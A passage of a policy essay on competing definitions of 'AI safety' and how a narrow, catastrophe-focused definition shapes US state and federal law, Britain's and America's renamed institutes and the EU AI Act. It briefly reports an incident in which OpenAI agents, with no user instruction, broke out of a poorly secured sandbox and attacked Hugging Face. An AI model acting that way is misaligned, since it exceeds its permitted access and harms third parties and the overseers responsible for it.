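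In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting between safety researchers and specialists in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he took the meeting as proof that the best hope of setting goals such as safety is to combine deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power. Two days of discussion cannot prove this, but they suggest that the two groups can work together without first agreeing on a definition.

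### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" ought to mean, a kind of inquiry philosophers call conceptual engineering. They call their own broad definition the Safety Conception and compare it with two rivals. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and research counts as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods.

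They judge a definition by whether it explains what unites the field's typical research projects, and by whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The Safety Conception explains what unites the field better than any narrower or wider definition does.
2. Any way of choosing research priorities and experts other than the one in the Safety Conception is likely to reduce harm less.
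3. So the Safety Conception is the best definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the claim about unity with an example. Philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs both aim to prevent harm from AI, though they look unrelated. The Catastrophic Conception arbitrarily excludes much technical research, because experiments on existing models often have no special connection with catastrophe. The Engineering Conception excludes the philosophical work. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would include projects that do not aim to prevent harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt that anything would unite the resulting field. They regard questions about power and legitimacy as largely separate from safety, which puts them at odds with Lazar and Nelson.

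The narrow definition, which includes single deaths, is probably even worse than the Catastrophic Conception at uniting the field, because it does not explain why a soldier killed by a drone counts and a pedestrian killed by a car does not. Its defenders can reply that they are not trying to describe a field of research. Similarly, governments require doctors to report certain diseases without expecting those diseases to share a single nature.

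To support the claim about harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each definition. The community that follows the Safety Conception chooses projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and politicians consult the people who know most about preventing it. In the community organised around catastrophe, work on smaller or present harms automatically gets low priority. Researchers who experiment on existing models also have to argue that their results will apply to future ones, and the people most willing to do so already share the field's outlook. Developers can talk about the safety of future systems while resisting effective regulation.

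Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that under the Safety Conception, work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, although they suspect that it does not prevent more.

### Choosing priorities with limited attention

With unlimited time and perfect information, the claim about harm would be close to a mathematical truth, because someone who can choose from every project will do at least as well as someone who can choose from only some. But comparing projects takes time that an organisation could spend carrying them out.

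Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 12 months of staff time and needs a month to assess each area of harm. With a broad mandate, it assesses six areas and finds one where each remaining month of work prevents 10 serious injuries. With a narrow mandate, it assesses one area, where each month of work prevents 7.

broad mandate: (12 − 6) × 10 = 60 injuries prevented

narrow mandate: (12 − 1) × 7 = 77 injuries prevented

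The agency with the narrow mandate does better even though its area is less promising. If a month of work in that area prevented only 5 injuries, the agency would prevent 55 in total and do worse than the one with the broad mandate. Over 60 months, if the assessments didn't have to be repeated, the agency with the broad mandate would prevent 540 injuries and the one with the narrow mandate 413. A research field that will last for decades has time to compare many kinds of harm, but a new office with a one-year budget may not.

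Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that comparisons take time, and that an agency which narrows its work for this reason is still trying to reduce harm as much as it can. Their claim would then stand, but it would be less useful for settling the dispute, because a broad definition of the field would be compatible with a narrow mandate for any agency or team within it, provided that somebody has checked that the narrow mandate prevents more harm. The reply would also weaken their recommendation that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, because separate teams might be a sensible division of labour.

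Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that their imagined broad community chooses projects on their merits, but a real one might follow headlines, donors or whatever is easiest to count. Biased decisions happen every day and leave records, whereas nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic. Governments tend to neglect rare disasters even when the estimates are clear. In 2019 an international panel warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money. A budget reserved for rare disasters might therefore prevent more harm than open competition among projects, even if everyone involved wanted to reduce harm.

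So the claim about harm is plausible as a goal for the whole field. It is much weaker as advice on designing an institution with little time and money, and many advocates of a narrow definition have such institutions in mind.

### Refusing the word

Some people who care about the harms that a broad definition would add do not want them called safety issues. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), policy director of the American research organisation Data & Society, accepts that the phrase is politically useful because it brings together people worried about extinction and people worried about housing and work. But he objects that the shared term favours remedies everyone can accept, such as audits, standards and reports. He argues that activists who object to constant surveillance, or to workers' loss of power, can then argue only about how well a company has carried out its audit.

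Chen takes his historical evidence from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who studied how President Truman's administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs. The administration defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". She argues that this definition made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate, so that reformers turned to modernising the police, and the prisons grew.

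One analogy from the 1940s cannot show that "AI safety" will have the same effect. California's SB 53 fits the prediction fairly well, since it mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents. But SB 1047 also used the language of safety, and its requirements were stricter. The governor's veto of SB 1047 and the compromise that followed explain why SB 53 is weaker better than the word "safety" does. Chen's organisation, Data & Society, still uses the term. Its *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* is a reading list for people who want to advance AI safety, and the first item is Lazar and Nelson's article.

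Andrew Ng dislikes the word "safety" for almost the opposite reason, because he thinks it slows AI down. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), he proposes saying "responsible AI" instead. He argues that an aeroplane's safety depends on how engineers built it, because a badly built one is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. A laptop is neither safe nor unsafe, because whether it causes harm depends on how people use it, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He wants to stamp out harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography and potentially unsafe medical diagnoses, without treating the technology as the problem.

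Even the laptop is an imperfect example, since manufacturers have recalled models whose batteries could catch fire. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Ng wrote, is a bigger problem for his argument. No user told the agents to break into another company, and OpenAI's training was part of the cause, so the agents resembled Ng's faulty aeroplane. Ng could point out that OpenAI was also careless in how it used the agents, because it had secured its sandbox poorly. The failure would then have come from both construction and use.

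### AI as an amplifier

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also deny that safety is mainly a feature of the model. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They worry more than Ng does about the consequences. In their founding essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but reject descriptions of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

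In October 2026 they applied this view to the dispute about extinction. They regard AI as an amplifier of existing risks, such as pandemics and a cascading failure of the internet. They agree with many people in the safety movement that governments spend far too little on such dangers. They also worry about gradual damage, such as the decline in news traffic. Their concerns are broad, but they do not think that AI developers should be expected to deal with most of them.

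Breakthrough Journal similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the measures needed are less novel than either those who predict catastrophe or their critics suggest.

The amplifier view is a useful correction to the idea that a well-behaved model is enough, but it does not make the model unimportant. For deliberate attacks one can write:

expected deaths = attempts × chance of success × deaths per success

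Safeguards on a model can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and better preparation can lower the number of deaths from each successful attack. If safeguards halve that chance and preparation halves those deaths, expected deaths fall to a quarter. A government with enough money therefore has reason to do both. The view fits loss of control less well. In the Hugging Face incident, there was no human attacker whose abilities the agents amplified.

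Narayanan and Kapoor also have an explanation for the attention to extinction. Hacks are in the news every day, so the attack on Hugging Face produced only a few headlines. Coxon's resignation, which came with a vivid prediction, attracted far more coverage. This complicates the case for a budget reserved for rare disasters, because the public may neglect one rare disaster while exaggerating another.

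### Facts, strategy and values

The most important factual disagreement is about how soon, if ever, AI systems could kill very large numbers of people without human help. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and is glad that people research them, but he expects AI's large effects to take decades. Others think that a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. People who expect it that soon have a strong reason to concentrate on that one danger, rather than work on many as they could if they had decades.

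In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many competing models in many hands, whereas people who fear extinction often want a few models under tight control. He says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. The definition matters here because a policy that reduces the risk from one of the four routes could increase a danger that the narrow definition leaves out, such as concentrated power.

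People who agree on the facts may still differ on strategy. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, suggests that the safety movement should diversify, with some advocates appealing to politicians who are tough on crime and others seeking allies on labour policy. Each group could then use the meaning that suits its audience, but opponents could more easily claim that the movement changes its story. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames the movement's weakness on its insularity and argues that it may have to give up some control over its message to gain wider support. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes activists who want to copy the climate movement's broad public appeal, an aim that not everyone in the field supports. The weakness of a broad alliance is that a slogan can hide disagreements until the alliance has to write a law.

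Agreeing on a narrow definition does not produce a common strategy either. The online post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides people who fear superintelligence into those who want their own company or country to build it first and those who want nobody to race. This disagreement sharpened in the autumn of 2026, when Alexander opposed the idea that employees who think their company is reckless should resign and alert the world. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises Alexander's alternative as letting the more careful companies go as fast as they can and use their lead to make AI safer. Buterin thinks this differs little in practice from a nationalist race. He also thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has moved from seeking large coalitions to relying on small ones.

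The factions that Texas Public Radio describes only partly match the two definitions. The "safetyists", such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and the effective altruists are closest to the narrow definition, while the AI ethics camp, whose best-known members include Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, is closest to the broad one. But much of the populist right shares the ethicists' worries about jobs and corporate power while disagreeing with them on much else. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, play down safety concerns in general. The tech right adds that America must beat China, and some of its leading figures have founded a campaign group, Leading the Future, to support pro-AI candidates. People who mainly want less regulation may prefer whichever definition leads to fewer rules.

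People who accepted the same forecasts could still disagree about values. Suppose a government could spend the same money on preventing either one death or a thousand unfair rejections by hiring software. Better evidence would not settle which it should choose. Evidence also would not persuade Chen that a well-audited surveillance system is acceptable, because he objects to the surveillance itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini already take a position on part of this question when they judge a definition by how much harm it helps to prevent, because that test counts harms and not wrongs.

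No pollster appears to have asked what people take "AI safety" to mean, so nobody knows which meaning the public has in mind. Even the term "AI" is ambiguous in surveys. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls of Americans from 2025. In the Ipsos poll, 42 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41 per cent thought the reverse. In the Pew poll, 50 per cent were concerned and only 10 per cent were excited. The polls asked different questions, which may account for some of the gap, but after repeating one of them Second Raven concluded that the answers also depend on what people think "AI" is.

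Claims that voters support "AI safety" are therefore hard to interpret. A parent may be thinking of how chatbots affect teenagers, while a translator may be thinking of losing work. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing computer technology as the country's most important problem, so many people may have no settled view of the phrase. Pollsters would learn more by describing a biased hiring program, an armed drone and a chatbot that encourages suicide, and asking which are safety problems.

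## What a narrow definition does to regulation

No law adopts the narrow definition of AI safety word for word. American laws on frontier models come closest, because most of the catastrophic risks they regulate involve harm to people through weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

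### Which companies have to comply

SB 315 applies to companies that develop frontier models, not to the businesses that use them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a frontier developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds.

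Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 1 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and sells it to employers to screen job applications. The training takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/17,000 of the threshold. SB 315 would not apply to the model even if it rejected every woman who applied for a job in Chicago. The act also would not apply to a bank that refuses loans with the help of a rented frontier model, because the bank did not train the model.

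A bank that adapts a freely available frontier model is harder to classify. The act adds the computing used for later modifications to the computing used for the original training run, so on a literal reading even a small amount of extra training might make the bank a frontier developer. It would also be a large one, because the revenue test counts all of a company's income, not only income from AI. Legislators probably did not intend the act to treat a bank this way.

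A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would avoid the problem by also setting a threshold for AI spending. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company would count as a large developer if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The thresholds for the bill's "very large" tier are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. The companies in this table are invented.

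| Company | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Established developer with a frontier model, $20 billion in yearly revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Start-up with a frontier model, $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developer with lighter duties | Large frontier developer |
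| Maker of hiring software with a small model and $800 million in yearly revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bank that rents a frontier model | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrow definition explains why the hiring software is missing from both laws, but it does not require legislators to regulate developers or to measure computing power. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes AB 1864, a law that tackles biological threats by regulating companies that synthesise genes. These companies will have to verify their customers' identities and check the genetic material they send out. That could stop a terrorist whichever model he used, including one far below the threshold.

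### Published plans, incident reports and audits

From 2028, SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk and how they protect unreleased models from theft. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The type of system card that developers already publish is enough if it contains the required items.

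Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours.

The main addition to the Californian model is a yearly audit by an independent third party, also from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI and a supporter of the bill, points out that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A company that does everything it promised passes, even if its model is still risky to release.

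Suppose a framework allows the release of any model that less than doubles a beginner's chance of making a pathogen. The company measures an increase of 80 per cent and releases the model. The auditor should find that the company complied, and the act does not require the auditor to decide whether doubling was a sensible limit.

TechNet, an industry group, made nearly the opposite complaint, telling legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Both complaints come from the lack of an agreed standard for how safe a frontier model should be. Letting each company set its own standard makes the audit less subjective but also less demanding.

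A law with a narrow subject can still impose heavy duties. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to retain an outside organisation to assess whether their precautions are good enough. The bill defines precautions as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days at a time after a full one. A developer that defied the order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

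### Who receives the reports

In Illinois, incident reports go to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and to the attorney general. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services. Emergency agencies are a reasonable choice for handling an epidemic or a power grid failure, since they already coordinate hospitals, police and utilities. They have much less reason to know how to judge whether a lender's software treats Black applicants unfairly.

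New York is a partial exception, because its amended RAISE Act puts the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Illinois is another, because its attorney general also enforces consumer protection law. But only the state can enforce SB 315, so injured people cannot sue over a violation of the act, although they can still sue under ordinary law.

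At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Justice Department has set up a task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its targets as foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people and companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes. The task force also takes over the work of an earlier group that the department formed to challenge state AI laws. The same officials will therefore coordinate both action against the misuse of AI and lawsuits against states that regulate AI.

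Alondra Nelson helped lead the White House science office while it drafted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In remarks carried by Puresource News, she describes "a convergence around a narrow vision of AI regulation" among the White House, OpenAI and Congress, centred on national security and frontier models. The convergence is real, but its effects are still hard to judge. Illinois, for example, will not publish its first summary of incidents until 2029.

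### Tests before harm and records after it

A regulator cannot learn much about rare catastrophes by waiting for them. If an event has the same chance, p, of happening each year, the chance of n years without one is:

P(no event in n years) = (1 − p)^n

Even if the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic were as high as one half each year, three years in a row without one would happen one time in eight. The absence of such an epidemic so far is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small, so the frontier-model laws have to rely on tests and forecasts. Illinois, for example, asks large developers for a quarterly summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

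Everyday harms, by contrast, leave records. Under a rule of thumb that American civil-rights agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate in hiring is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An investigator can check this without knowing how an employer's software works. If the software accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.6, which is a reason to look further.

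Tests before release can also miss harms that are rare in each conversation but common in total. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 99% chance of missing the problem. If the public had 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the chatbot would encourage self-harm about 100 times a day. Complaints, hospital records and lawsuits would be more likely than the test to reveal the problem.

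SB 315 collects some records of injury, but only for the kinds of incident on SB 53's list. If a chatbot harms its user while the developer remains in control, the developer usually has nothing to report. The FRONTIER Act would widen reporting to thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody, so the attack on Hugging Face might qualify. This would produce more evidence about near misses, but none about harm from chatbots that remain under their developers' control.

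### Child safety, work and product liability

Other laws cover many of the harms that the frontier-model laws omit. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots built on models of any size. Their operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas SB 315 withholds the right to sue.

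On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of bills on work, health care and deepfakes. Employers may not rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss somebody, and they must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. Doctors may use their own judgment when software recommends a treatment, and developers of such software must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. Newsom presents these laws as part of the state's "AI safety framework". California therefore uses "AI safety" broadly in its announcements, but it regulates catastrophic risk in a separate statute.

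This division of labour can work well, since labour officials know more about dismissals than an emergency agency does. But it depends on legislators passing each of the other laws. A worker in a state without such a law may have no right to human review of a dismissal, and even California's rule on layoffs only provides information and does not protect jobs.

Product liability law applies without new legislation, but generally only after someone is injured. It also leaves courts to decide questions a statute could have settled, such as whether a chatbot is a product. Parents who sue over a suicide have to pay for experts and persuade a court that the chatbot contributed to the death, whereas SB 243 requires precautions before anyone dies.

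### The renamed institutes

In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. If a definition of safety determines what a government does, the work of both institutes should have changed.

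Britain's announcement formally narrowed the institute's remit. The institute had counted biased outputs among the properties relevant to safety, but the government now said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government listed chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks as its concerns, but it also added a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, so the remit was still wider than a definition restricted to injury and death.

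The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the time that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its later work mostly supports both claims. It continued to test models for cyber-attack and biological risks, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It also kept studying societal questions. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published a study in *Science* of how well chatbots change political opinions, with nearly 77,000 participants.

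The American remit changed more. The original institute's strategy had covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Its successor, CAISI, kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers but dropped individual rights from its mission. It also took on assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against foreign regulation. When commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

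The tests themselves have changed less. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological, cyber and software-development abilities before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to give CAISI similar access to early versions of their models. The new work includes a September 2025 evaluation of the security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's political narratives, which has little to do with either the narrow or the broad definition of AI safety.

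Politics better explains both changes. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, months before the American institute changed its name. In March, *Wired* reported that the government had told the institute's research partners to remove the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their agreement. Officials who wanted to narrow the meaning of "safety" would have had no reason to delete the word. Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington.

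The narrow definition may still have influenced which work survived. Tests for pathogens and cyber-attacks could continue under the name "security" because they had never depended on views about fairness, but work on bias could not be justified that way.

### Europe's two tracks

The EU AI Act regulates both dangerous models and harmful uses without defining "AI safety" as one or the other. One set of rules applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

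The other set applies to uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. The Act bans some uses, such as inferring workers' emotions for reasons other than health or safety. It classifies others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance, will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

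The hiring program that SB 315 does not cover would therefore have to meet these rules in Europe, even with only 1 billion parameters. If its maker had built it on a frontier model, both sets of rules could apply, one to the model's developer and the other to the hiring program's maker.

Enforcement is also divided. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can demand the documents they need. This division addresses the concern that one agency would have to handle every effect of AI, but it requires many agencies to have enough staff and technical knowledge.

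The breadth of Europe's law has also made it slower to apply. The duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, but those for high-risk uses do not apply yet. Regulating a system's use is harder than regulating its size, because hiring, credit, education and policing each need their own standards. Until the high-risk duties apply, a European applicant rejected by biased software has to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws, as an American applicant does.

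### California's auditors and the White House accord

In September 2026, California and the White House both turned to outside auditors, but in very different ways. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI systems. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says the industry cannot "grade its own homework".

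Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires companies to be audited. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and sets rules on their independence, such as a ban on assessing their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in AI risks.

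Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the laws cover any assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. They therefore extend beyond catastrophic risk. An audit of hiring software or a frontier model could qualify if a California statute requires the controls.

SB 813 could also affect lawsuits over AI. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", its liability. Courts have yet to interpret this. A jury might reasonably give the company credit for an audit that examined the cause of the injury. That credit would make less sense if the auditor had studied only bioweapons and the case concerned a teenager's suicide.

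Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward. He also asked for recommendations by mid-November on stricter measures, including auditors stationed inside AI companies, a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and reports of loss of control beyond those SB 53 requires.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

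The accord's scope is close to the narrow definition. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's commitment to monitor models in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, as happened at Hugging Face. The list of risks leaves out autonomous weapons, bias and children's use of chatbots.

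Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company could therefore choose a different auditor and test, which would make the results hard for outsiders to compare. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Until then, a company that breaks its promise risks its reputation but faces no penalty under the accord.

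On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Newsom responded by ordering California to keep the old name. Neither order changes what any company must do.

### Federal pre-emption

Whether these state laws last depends partly on Congress, which can override, or pre-empt, them but has not done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

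The Trump administration has since tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws. EPIC, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

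Obernolte and Trahan's first proposal in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would have restricted state regulation for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

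The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has a much narrower pre-emption clause. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering incident reporting, independent audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, apply general laws and regulate the businesses that use AI. The clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

A federal law that pre-empted state laws on AI safety could override state rules on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots if it defined AI safety broadly. Courts would have less reason to strike those rules down if the law covered only catastrophic risk, so a narrow definition helps people who care about other harms in this case. The protection would still depend on how judges read the exceptions, since a rule on chatbot design can look like a duty on developers even when it is meant to protect children.

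On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor" pre-emption, under which state laws that protect people better than the federal one would survive. It may be hard to decide which law is more protective, because each can be stricter for a different company. SB 315 puts a profitable company with little AI spending in its highest tier, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act does the same for a start-up that spends heavily and earns little. A national company would still have to meet the strictest state's rules, the problem that industry groups want Congress to solve.

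The bill remains in committee and will expire with the current Congress in January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, a Republican state legislator, an industry lobbyist and EPIC's director disagreed about pre-emption, but none predicted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

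State officials mostly want federal rules that leave their own in place. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for mandatory safety tests and uniform incident reports, and asked it not to pre-empt state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### Cheap claims and binding law

Critics of a narrow definition fear that companies will meet a few inexpensive duties and then present their products as safe. The duties mostly affect the leading developers, which already publish system cards and safety frameworks, so complying costs them little. The highest penalty in SB 315 is $3 million, which a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue brings in every 80 minutes or so. The EU can fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

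OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Their support may mean that the bill requires little of them, as critics charge, but they may also sincerely want regulation or prefer one set of rules to fifty.

Supporters of the narrow approach can reply that a binding law with modest duties is better than a voluntary promise. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Once the law applies, a company can face a penalty for ignoring its own framework, but not for ignoring the White House accord. The company can still weaken its framework, but it must announce and explain the change. No such law was in force when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.

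Colorado's experience also supports the reply. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, a subject the frontier-model laws leave out. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker one based on giving people notice. Over the same months, Illinois passed a frontier-model law with the support of the industry's two best-known developers.

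But elsewhere, a narrow subject was neither enough to get a bill passed nor necessary. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic harm. In Utah, a bill with the same computing threshold as SB 315 died in the state senate after the Trump administration called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots, so it was not purely a frontier-model bill. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections, and California's September laws cover work, health care and deepfakes. The reply is right that modest frontier-model laws are easier to pass, but their modest duties probably helped at least as much as their narrow subject.

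The charge is most convincing about what companies can claim afterwards. From 2028, a developer could pass its yearly audit and truthfully advertise that it complies with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act while defending lawsuits over suicides linked to its chatbot. Most customers would not know that the audit did not cover suicide. Consumer protection law offers some remedy, since the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety. California's AB 1405 also helps by requiring every audit report to state what the auditor examined and the audit's limitations.
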